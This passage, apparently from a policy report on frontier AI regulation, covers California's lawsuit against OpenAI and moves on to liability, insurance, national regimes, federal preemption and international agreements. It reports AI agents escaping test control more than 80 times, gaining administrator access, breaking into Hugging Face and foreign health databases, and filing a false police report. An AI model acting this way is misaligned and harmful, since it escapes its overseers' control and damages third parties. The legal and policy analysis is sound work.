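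The states have mostly investigated OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that several of them subpoenaed the company in June over the safety of ChatGPT's users, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. A company preparing to do so has to tell investors about serious legal risks, so an investigation can be costly well before any fine. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the 15 attorneys general wrote their joint letter demanding an explanation. On 24 August one of them subpoenaed OpenAI over what the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) described as the company's lack of oversight and safeguards. California also served a subpoena around the end of September.

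A subpoena carries legal force, unlike a letter requesting information, but California says it still got little from OpenAI. It says the company provided public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that described selected incidents in general terms. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state's account is right, a developer can make investigators wait months for information about incidents recorded only in its own logs.

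### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. It was the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53. California courts allow plaintiffs to use the ban on "unlawful" practices to enforce other statutes, so a breach of SB 53 could still play a part in the case. Press accounts describe only the two older laws.

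Much of the case is about deception. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that its tests ran under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that the company was at the same time removing safeguards from the models it was testing and ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. It also claims that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which closely resembles what SB 53 forbids.

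Under the older Unfair Competition Law, the state can ask a judge to order a company to change its practices, whereas SB 53's remedy is a fine when a company violates its framework. State emergency officials had also said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, which would have complicated a case under that law.

The complaint puts the number of times that agents slipped out of OpenAI's control during tests at more than 80, a count that the company itself gave to state investigators. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state considers this figure higher than any the company had disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) rightly cautions that these were self-reported losses of control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta blurred the difference when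 he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The complaint also alleges that agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI and attacked foreign government databases that held health information.

The nuisance claim is riskier. A public nuisance interferes with the rights of a whole community, as a blocked road or a polluted river does. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. American courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld a nuisance verdict against paint makers that had promoted lead paint decades earlier, and they later settled for $305 million. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment over opioids because it thought such claims belonged in product law. California's courts are more receptive to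 nuisance claims than Oklahoma's, but the lead paint was already in people's homes, while much of the danger in OpenAI's case lies in future tests.

The state wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and restore money or property it acquired through it. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation, from each defendant. The total would depend on what a court counted as a violation. Two defendants would together owe $400,000 if it counted each of 80 losses of control, or $5 billion if it counted each of a million Californians who had relied on misleading claims about safety. A high count has a precedent in a case about pelvic mesh implants, in which a California judge found about 275,000 violations by Johnson & Johnson and set penalties of $1,250 for each. An appeal court upheld roughly $302 million of the total in 2022.

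The court order that California is seeking against OpenAI may be the most important remedy. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the order would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments. If the state won the order, a judge would supervise how a frontier developer tests unreleased models, which no American frontier law currently provides for.

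OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be targeting it alone for a problem that all the leading developers have found in their own models. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company also pointed to its published reports, its stronger safeguards and a new way of identifying when agents act against its instructions. Anthropic and Meta have had similar incidents, but this is a better argument for suing them too than for dropping the case. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

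Four non-profit groups have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents such as an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Unlike the Attorney General, private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property themselves.

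### Suits over harm to users

Most lawsuits against OpenAI concern people who used ChatGPT. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the complaint has ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. In October a bipartisan group of eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. Reuters counts more than 30 suits over the February mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

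None of these cases involves a catastrophe as SB 53 defines one. They matter to frontier regulation because courts will have to decide questions that a catastrophe would also raise, such as whether an AI system counts as a product and whether its developer is responsible for what a user does with it.

### Negligence and strict liability

To win a negligence case, a claimant must show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand used in 1947 in a case about a runaway barge. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

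B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it reduces the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose Marram could spend $2 million on a better test environment that would cut the yearly chance of a billion-dollar break-out from 1.5% to 0.5%. The precaution is worth 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million, so Marram would be negligent to go without it.

In practice nobody knows P, the probability of harm, so courts also look at what similar companies do. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that testing organisations such as METR have told Congress that many frontier developers mainly use other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or use prompts to restrain them. A developer that does the same could claim to have followed normal practice, but courts can find a whole industry careless. Judge Learned Hand did so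 in 1932, when he held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios, even though few of their competitors carried them.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. They apply a weaker version to defective products, where the claimant must still prove a defect. For a design defect, that often means showing that a safer design was feasible, so the argument closely resembles one for negligence. Claimants therefore tend to plead both strict liability and negligence, as in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026).

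American law has not settled whether software is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's death to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

Product liability law is suited to cases where a chatbot harms its user, but it fits the Hugging Face break-in poorly because Hugging Face was not using OpenAI's agents and one of the models behind them was unreleased. To win a lawsuit, Hugging Face would probably have to prove negligence or persuade a court that testing hacking agents is abnormally dangerous.

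Businesses that lost income but had no property damage could find it even harder to recover their losses. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that shops near a huge gas leak could not recover purely financial losses through a negligence claim. If an AI agent shut down a payment network for a week, many affected businesses might be in the same position.

The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects how many risks a company takes. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care pays nothing, however many dangerous models it trains. Under strict liability, each additional model adds some expected cost, so the developer has a reason to train fewer of them or to find precautions that a court would not have thought to require. The usual objection to strict liability is that it could discourage useful work, because the developer pays for all the harm its models cause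 but receives only some of the benefit. If an AI system helps to cure a disease, for example, patients gain far more than the developer earns.

### When a company cannot pay

Liability deters companies by making them pay for the harm they cause, but a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer has $30 billion in assets and a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the developer's shareholders expect to lose only 1% of $30 billion, or $300 million. A precaution that costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion a year but the shareholders' expected loss by only $150 million, so a developer that cares only about profit wouldn't pay for it.

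A developer could cause more harm than it can pay for, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. The harm could plausibly reach a trillion dollars. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion, and an engineered pandemic could do similar damage. Bankruptcy would cap what victims recovered from a developer that had helped to cause one, and in the very worst cases no courts would be functioning to hear their claims.

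The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts charge companies for these risks before a disaster happens, by adding punitive damages when a smaller accident occurs. If an escaped agent did $5 million of damage, and the same carelessness had carried a one-in-10,000 chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, the expected cost of that disaster would be $100 million. The company would then pay $100 million in punitive damages on top of the $5 million.

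This is the most promising answer to the problem in theory, but courts would struggle to apply it. Juries would have to estimate a risk for which experts' estimates differ by more than a factor of a hundred. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual damages, and in this example they are 20 times the actual damages.

### Compulsory insurance

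Another option is to require developers to carry liability insurance, for example a $10 billion policy, before they train or release a frontier model. An insurer would have its own money at stake, so it would inspect the developer, charge more for risky practices and refuse the worst applicants. Boiler insurers have worked this way since the 1860s, when explosions were common and policies included inspections. Insurance would also help compensate victims if the developer went bankrupt.

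The obvious model for AI liability and insurance is American nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of each plant must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all reactor operators must contribute, up to a combined total of roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability there, and Congress decides what to do about any further costs. Because operators share the cost of each other's accidents, they have a strong reason to care about each other's safety.

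If six frontier developers each pledged $10 billion, the $60 billion pool would cover a very bad cyberattack but only 6% of a trillion-dollar disaster. The government would end up covering the rest, whether or not it had promised to, and would have collected no premium. A legislature could charge developers a yearly fee for this implicit cover, with a lower fee for careful companies, though some public body would still have to decide which companies were careful.

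Insurers would face the same difficulty. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which designs were dangerous, but nobody has data on AI catastrophes. A flaw in a popular model could also cause losses for thousands of customers on the same day, which insurers try to avoid. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use new standard wording to exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. If legislators required cover that no insurer would sell, they would in effect ban frontier training.

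### Liability as the main instrument

Supporters of liability start from the fact that developers know far more about their models than officials do. A legislator who writes a list of safeguards will get some of them wrong, and the list will soon be out of date. A company that has to pay for harm can choose its own safeguards and replace them when something better comes along. The argument depends on three claims:

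1. The company can foresee and reduce the harm more cheaply than anybody else.
2. Courts can trace the harm back to the company.
3. The company will have enough money to pay.

Small and medium-sized harms often meet all of these conditions. The Hugging Face case is good evidence for this approach, because general law applied to conduct that California officials said fell outside SB 53's reporting duty, and nobody had to define a critical safety incident first. Litigation can also force a company to hand over internal documents, which SB 53 does much less.

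The claims become less plausible as the harm grows, so liability is weakest for the harms that frontier laws were written to prevent. If a terrorist used several models and a textbook to make a pathogen, the developers would argue that the terrorist caused the deaths and that the textbook would have been enough. If someone had modified an open-weight model first, there might be no logs of what it did. The third claim fails for nearly any harm on the scale of Covid-19.

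Liability helps least when companies hide information. A developer that carefully counts its losses of control creates evidence for future plaintiffs, which it could avoid by not looking. The figure of 80 in California's complaint came from OpenAI's own admission. Other developers may decide to count less carefully, unless a law requires them to keep records and report what they find. Liability and reporting duties therefore work better together.

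California weakened this combination when it passed SB 53. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the state had traded away liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. State officials don't seem to think lawsuits are enough either. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reported that, two days after Bonta sued, California published legislative recommendations that included safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers.

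### What legal pressure has changed so far

OpenAI changed some of its practices after July. It said publicly that it was building more isolated test environments and spending significantly more on stopping agents that misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promised transparency "even when significance is uncertain".

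These changes came before California's suit, so the suit can't have caused them. The letter that the attorneys general had already sent in August may have contributed. But by then OpenAI had also had to explain itself to Hugging Face, its customers, Congress and the press, and pressure from any of them could have led to the same changes. OpenAI also had its own reasons to fix its test environment after losing control of hundreds of agents.

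An earlier case looks a little stronger, because specific changes followed a suit on the same subject. In September 2025, Bonta said he was "encouraged" by steps OpenAI had taken after a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide (Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025)). But the death had also caused a public outcry, and the states that sued in October 2026 evidently didn't think the changes had gone far enough.

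Legal pressure has done more to reveal information. Reuters notes that developers have often disclosed break-outs weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. California learned of more than 80 losses of control because its Attorney General asked about them, and his lawsuit made them public.

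## How the national regimes compare

Most governments have regulated frontier AI through institutions they already had, just as California sued OpenAI under laws far older than the technology. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer and found that four in five of the bodies governing general-purpose AI had mandates that predated it. The powers those bodies already had explain many of the differences between regimes.

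### How the parts of each regime fit together

The EU has the most complete regime. It combines a binding statute and a detailed code with an office that can demand documents, and the Commission can fine a provider or take its model off the market. The EU's greatest power is control of its single market, because nearly all frontier developers are foreign companies that want to sell there. According to CSIS, legislators wrote the duties in broad terms because generative AI was so new, and left the details to the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Schwab and colleagues add that following the Code doesn't give a company a legal presumption of compliance with the Act. Only an official technical standard can do that, and none exists yet for these models.

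American states can legislate while Congress is deadlocked, but they have small agencies and few technical staff. Requiring companies to publish information suits them, because the companies do most of the work and an attorney general can enforce the requirement much like consumer law. California, New York and Illinois all require developers to publish frameworks and file confidential incident reports, and Illinois also requires an audit.

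The US federal government has the technical staff and security powers that the states lack, but it has no statute on frontier AI, so presidents have had to rely on executive orders, testing agreements and laws written for other purposes. This lets them loosen or tighten controls quickly. President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety in January 2025, and 17 months later his Commerce Department issued the directive that took Anthropic's newest models offline.

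China's main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration, which already supervised websites and apps, so its rules cover services that reach the public and focus on their content. It has added rules one subject at a time, on synthetic media in 2022, generative AI in 2023 and the labelling of AI-generated content in 2025. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) observe in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that China can add targeted rules quickly this way, but the limits of the regime are hard to see.

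The British government decided in 2023 not to create an AI regulator. It asked existing regulators, such as the Financial Conduct Authority, to apply five general principles in their own fields. That works when a bank uses a model to assess loans, but no sector regulator is responsible for the model itself. The AI Security Institute has the expertise to test frontier models but needs developers' consent to do so.

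South Korea and Japan each have an AI statute that both promotes and governs the industry. Korea has its own developers and chipmakers but also uses foreign models, and its AI Basic Act gives officials some authority over both domestic developers and foreign providers. The act sets separate duties for AI in sensitive uses and for models trained with the most compute, and it requires some foreign providers to appoint a local representative. Under Japan's AI Promotion Act, the government can request information, issue guidance and publicise companies' failure to comply, but it can't fine them. Japanese ministries have long steered industry through guidance, and the national strategy presents AI as a response to demographic pressure.

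Countries with no frontier developer can't control a model while a company is building it, so they mostly issue guidance or regulate how people use models. Brazil has binding rules on AI in its courts and on synthetic material in election campaigns, two areas where a judicial body could act without waiting for a general AI law. Singapore publishes detailed voluntary guidance, including a January 2026 framework for AI agents. India has a binding data protection law but only voluntary AI guidelines. Kenya, Nigeria and Chile have drafted duties for developers but haven't enacted them, and South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026.

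### One release in March 2027

Marram, the hypothetical developer, is a large Californian company that has signed the EU's Code. On Monday 15 March 2027 it releases a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, through an app and to business customers. If no law changes before then, these are its main duties.

| Where | Before release | On release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Notify the Commission that the model will pass 10^25 operations; give the AI Office the framework; arrange outside tests, unless an exception applies | Full model report to the AI Office; technical documents for businesses that build on the model; a copyright policy | Report serious incidents to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days |
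| California | Publish the framework; send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of risk from internal use | Publish the model report | Report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York | Publish the framework, describing its approach "in detail" | Publish the model report | Report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
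| China, if Marram offers the model to the mainland public | Pass the Cyberspace Administration's review and register | Label AI-generated content | Keep meeting the rules on content and user protection |
| UK | Nothing compulsory; testing with the AI Security Institute is voluntary | Nothing specific to frontier models | Follow general law, for example by reporting a serious leak of personal data to the Information Commissioner within 72 hours |

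The European duties start earliest. If Marram settled its training budget on 1 September 2026, its notice to the Commission was due by 15 September, six months before the release. Marram can send the AI Office an interim report on release day, 15 March, and the full report in early April, whereas California and New York expect the public version on release day. Illinois requires a disclosure statement in 2027 but no framework until 2028. The federal government may ask for access to the model up to 30 days before release, but Marram can refuse.

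Marram can run its tests once and use the results in the EU, California and New York. It could probably publish one framework for both states if the framework were detailed enough for New York. China would require a separate process, but American developers have generally kept their frontier models out of the mainland, usually even in "worldwide" releases. If Marram does the same, it has no obligations there.

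The regimes differ more in their rules for reporting incidents. Suppose Marram discovers on 5 April that an agent it had lost control of has tampered with a factory's machinery and killed a worker. Marram must report this to New York by 8 April, to the EU by 15 April and to California by 20 April. If the agent had only broken into the factory's network, Marram would have five days to report a serious breach under the EU's Code. It might have nothing to report in the two states, because their shared definition of a reportable incident depends on injury unless the agent deceived Marram in a way that raised the risk of a catastrophe.

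### What the comparative studies measured

Researchers have compared these regimes only by reading their texts. CSIS examined nine texts: six American state laws and bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal from Anthropic. It found that all nine call for developers to adopt and publish a safety framework and to assess and mitigate risks. The texts differ on who has duties, which models and risks they cover, and how much harm counts as a catastrophe.

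CSIS calls the four measures an emerging global baseline, but its sample is too narrow to show that. Two-thirds of the texts come from American states that borrowed from one another, and they include a vetoed bill and two that have not passed. None is a national law from Asia. CSIS also doesn't say who coded the texts or what rules they used. It puts the start of SB 53 a year late, in January 2027, and treats the law as covering only developers with at least $500 million in revenue, although smaller frontier developers have some duties too. A second reader would probably have caught these errors, but they don't change the main finding.

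Schwab and colleagues examined individual provisions in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, the UK, Japan and South Korea, but not the United States or China. They looked for rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting, and found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and bills.

Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Japan and Kenya covered all four areas with no binding rules. Only the EU had binding, economy-wide rules in every area, and no other jurisdiction legally required developers to evaluate their models. Fewer than a quarter of the rules that called for a risk assessment required sharing it with a named authority.

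One researcher handled each jurisdiction, often using AI to help extract the provisions, and outside experts checked the findings. This method is more open than CSIS's, but with only one coder per jurisdiction, it can't show how often two people would have agreed on how to read a text. Schwab and colleagues also acknowledge that they built their categories partly from the EU AI Act, so the EU was likely to do well. They warn that a high count of provisions shows how much a government has written on a subject, not how strict its rules are.

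Prabhakar and colleagues designed a system for scoring eight jurisdictions on 25 criteria, from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully specified), but have not yet published a full set of scores. In their one worked example, the EU's and South Korea's statutes would each get a 5 for legal force and Singapore's voluntary framework a 2. Singapore could still score higher than both on how clearly it describes a practice, because the system rates detail separately from legal force.

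The criteria fall into five categories, which count equally by default. A country that scored 5 on safety, 1 on innovation and 3 on everything else would average 3, and so would a country with those two scores reversed. Prabhakar and colleagues therefore advise readers to start with the category scores. They also want at least two people to score each country independently and publish how far they agreed, which would fix the main weakness in the other two studies.

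None of these researchers observed what companies or officials did. Schwab and colleagues say they can't tell whether companies file the required reports or whether authorities act on them. All of this work concerns the first of the four steps from a law's text to its effect on harm.

### How far the regimes are converging

The strongest evidence of convergence comes from within the United States. New York's original law differed markedly from California's in its definitions, duties and penalties, but an amendment introduced in January 2026 had removed most of the differences by March. In *The new frontier*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call this a remarkably rapid case of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states copy California. Illinois then adopted the same definitions. CSIS suspects a lock-in effect, because once a mild version of California's SB 53 became law, legislators elsewhere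 had a template that had already survived industry opposition.

Much of the similarity between the American and European rules comes from the overlap in the people who shaped them. Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code, while Rishi Bommasani worked on both the Code and the report that shaped SB 53. The same few companies and advocacy groups lobbied in both places. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence that frameworks are the right approach than if legislators had reached it independently.

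The main differences are in scope and enforcement. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that three models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations and about 15 with between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU's threshold of 10^25 covers all of these models, while the American threshold of 10^26 covers only three. The exact numbers are uncertain, but the difference is large. The EU's Code also covers large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights, which the state laws leave out. The EU's maximum fines are also much higher than California's.

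The GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that the EU's Act and a draft bill in Congress both follow the pattern of product-safety law. It considers the American draft more onerous because the bill requires outside assessors, while the EU lets manufacturers declare their own compliance. That contrast holds for many of the products the EU calls high-risk AI systems, but it is misleading for frontier models, because the Code calls for outside testing and the Commission can appoint its own evaluators.

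The regimes have converged, but mostly in the documents that American states and the EU ask developers for. China's binding rules don't require a safety framework. Most of the countries that Schwab and colleagues studied have adopted the terms of frontier regulation but made little of that regulation compulsory.

### How one jurisdiction's rules reach other countries

A government can sometimes regulate companies beyond its borders without persuading other governments to act. The law professor Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect. It works when a company can't afford to lose a large market and finds it cheaper to follow that market's strict rule everywhere than to run two versions of its product. The EU's data protection law is the standard example. Companies had to rebuild their systems for storing and processing personal data, and many then saw no reason to keep weaker ones for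 other customers.

Frontier AI only partly fits this pattern. Schwab and colleagues describe one view that AI compliance is easy to divide by market, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and give extensive documentation only to European officials. The opposing view is that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so a separate version for each market would cost too much. Each view can be right about different duties. If Marram trains its model to refuse requests about pathogens, users everywhere get the refusals, but it can send its report to the AI Office alone.

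After the US directive of June 2026, Anthropic trained a filter that changed Fable for users everywhere. For SB 53, it wrote a separate compliance framework and left its main safety policy unchanged. The GW Regulatory Studies Center predicts that developers will follow the strictest common standard everywhere. Anthropic's conduct makes that prediction more plausible for safeguards than for paperwork, but the center offers no evidence from the companies themselves.

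Direct copying of the EU's rules has been limited too. Of the 17 jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' study that define general-purpose AI, only South Korea joined the EU in using a capability threshold and a power to designate models, and it uses the American figure for the threshold rather than the EU's. CSIS doubts that the EU was the main source of the common approach, because President Biden's 2023 order set a compute threshold while European negotiators were still writing their chapter on general-purpose models.

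Colorado adopted rules resembling the EU's for high-risk systems, then abandoned them. Its 2024 law, the first comprehensive state AI law, required risk assessments against discrimination in areas such as hiring and lending. xAI and the US Justice Department sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based mainly on notices to consumers. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, argues that rules could spread abroad more easily when few politicians cared about them, and that the US government now treats control over American AI as a strategic interest.

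### SB 1047 and what replaced it

California's first attempt at a frontier law went further than anything the EU considered. SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and some expensively modified versions. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely and to report incidents within 72 hours. The bill also imposed duties on auditors and required companies that rent out computing clusters to check who their customers were. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome.

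Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then commissioned the expert report that led to SB 53.

SB 53 does little to address the governor's objection to the earlier bill, because it still leaves out smaller models. It drops the earlier bill's shutdown duty, duties on computing companies and heavier penalties, all of which the industry had reason to oppose. Industry pressure therefore explains these changes better than the governor's stated reason does, although the expert report also favoured transparency.

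### The dispute over federal override

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides ("preempts") conflicting state laws. Many technology companies want Congress to preempt state laws so that they face one set of rules instead of fifty. The main obstacle has been that Congress had no rules of its own to offer. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute gives the most common objection as "you can't preempt something with nothing" in Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026).

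The first attempt to preempt state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium on them, which Republicans put into a large budget bill in 2025. The Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill also failed.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump tried another route, Executive Order 14365. As Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) describe in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, it directed several agencies to put pressure on states with "onerous" AI laws:

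- The Justice Department was to form a task force to challenge state laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to identify the laws and withhold some broadband funding from the states concerned.
- The Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission were to develop federal positions that could displace state rules.
- Two White House advisers were to draft a law for Congress, which would leave states free to protect children, regulate data centres and set rules for their own use of AI.

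An executive order can't preempt state law by itself, and progress on this one was slow. The task force existed by January 2026, but an analysis on Mondaq that spring found that the other agencies' work had stalled. In March the White House published four pages of proposals to Congress, which had no legal force. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

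The order may still have influenced legislators. The GW Regulatory Studies Center credits it with rolling back or narrowing laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas. Colorado is a doubtful case because its legislature had postponed its law months before the order and business groups had opposed the law from the start. California, New York and Illinois went ahead regardless. As of late November, no court had ruled on the order's central theory, that states can't regulate AI in ways that conflict with national policy.

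### The bills in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which offered federal rules for large developers in exchange for preempting some state laws. Large developers would have had to publish frameworks much like California's and hire licensed auditors every six months. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A 30-day breach could therefore cost $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. For three years, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies build AI models, but they could still have regulated how AI is used.

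The draft would have had to pass through as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it up. They introduced the frontier rules on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes the bill as setting heavier duties for larger developers. The bill would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. General laws, such as those on consumer protection and civil rights, would remain. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would in effect become federal (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

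The remaining dispute is whether federal rules should be a ceiling or a floor. If Congress required one audit a year and Illinois wanted two, a ceiling would block the second audit and a floor would allow it. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones. Someone would have to decide which law is more protective, and that could be hard. For example, a state might demand incident reports within 24 hours but define an incident so narrowly that companies seldom had to file one.

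If federal law set only a floor, which states could exceed, companies would miss out on much of the benefit of a single national rule. If it set a ceiling, Congress, which has not agreed on anything so far, would decide how far state laws could go.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. By 1 December they held at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Any bill that has not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January lapses, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would have to introduce it again.

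Congress now looks unlikely to broadly preempt state AI laws. *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that Democratic proposals have generally treated federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed. It also notes that Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the committee that handles AI, has opposed overriding state laws with a comprehensive federal one. In September, 26 state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress not to preempt state laws. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law, SB 53, won a seat in the House. WilmerHale advises companies to expect federal rules on top of state ones.

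A strong federal law will also be hard to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join all the Democrats. President Trump could then veto the bill. If every member voted, overriding the veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours who wants much stricter rules, thinks popular measures such as whistleblower protection and incident reporting might get that many votes. He expects that anything tougher would have to go into a bill the president can't easily veto, such as the annual defence bill, or wait for another shock like the attack on Hugging Face.

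State governments may act sooner. Democrats gained full control of six more of them, took over five attorney general offices from Republicans, and now hold 30 governorships. Many of the new officials campaigned on data centres, surveillance and pricing algorithms, so their first AI laws and lawsuits may have little to do with frontier models.

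## Agreements between governments

Even a strict national law leaves a gap, because a model trained in one country can attack computers in another. Governments have tried to close it with summits, expert panels, a treaty and a planned hotline. What they agree to share or give up varies a great deal:

- *Shared science:* a common account of what AI can do and how dangerous it is.
- *Shared testing methods:* common ways to measure a model.
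- *Shared rules:* common duties for the companies in each country.
- *Mutual restraint:* each state gives up something it could have done, on condition that the others do too.

| Agreement | Kind | Who takes part | What it obliges |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Shared science | Governments and companies, with a new host each time | Nothing binding |
| UN scientific panel | Shared science | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | A yearly report |
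| International network of AI institutes | Shared testing methods | At its launch, nine countries and the EU; not China | Nothing binding |
| US–China dialogue | Shared testing methods, so far only planned | The two governments | Further talks and an incident channel |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | Shared rules, voluntary | Companies that volunteer | Public answers to a questionnaire |
| UN dialogue on AI governance | Shared rules, at the stage of discussion | All UN members | Nothing binding |
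| Council of Europe convention | Shared rules | States that ratify it, in Europe or elsewhere | Binding duties on those states |
| Trump–Xi understanding on military AI | Mutual restraint | The two presidents | An unwritten promise |

### Science and testing

At the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier models. The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, probably the most substantial product of the summit series. The 2026 edition lists more than 30 countries and organisations that nominated experts to advise on it. The list includes China but not the United States, although many of the writers work at American institutions. The report makes no policy recommendations, which probably helps governments that disagree about regulation to support it.

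The later summits moved away from safety. At Seoul in 2024, companies made the firmest promises, and at Paris in 2025, the US and the UK declined to sign the closing statement. India hosted the 2026 summit, and its technology minister wrote in the report's foreword that fair access to computing and data was essential too. A country with no frontier developer may reasonably want something in return for supporting safety rules that mostly protect other countries' lead.

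The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel in August 2025 and appointed the members in February 2026, over American opposition. The panel covers AI as a whole, and its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. The resolution that created the panel also set up a dialogue in which governments compare their approaches, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

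The network of AI institutes began work in November 2024. In its first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could change the results. Such differences matter for agreements between governments. If two governments agree to restrict any model that scores above 60% on a hacking test, and one measures 55% where the other measures 65%, they will disagree about whether the restriction applies. Later exercises covered other languages and AI agents. The network removed the word "safety" from its name in December 2025. It does not give any institute the right to test models.

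### A treaty and a questionnaire

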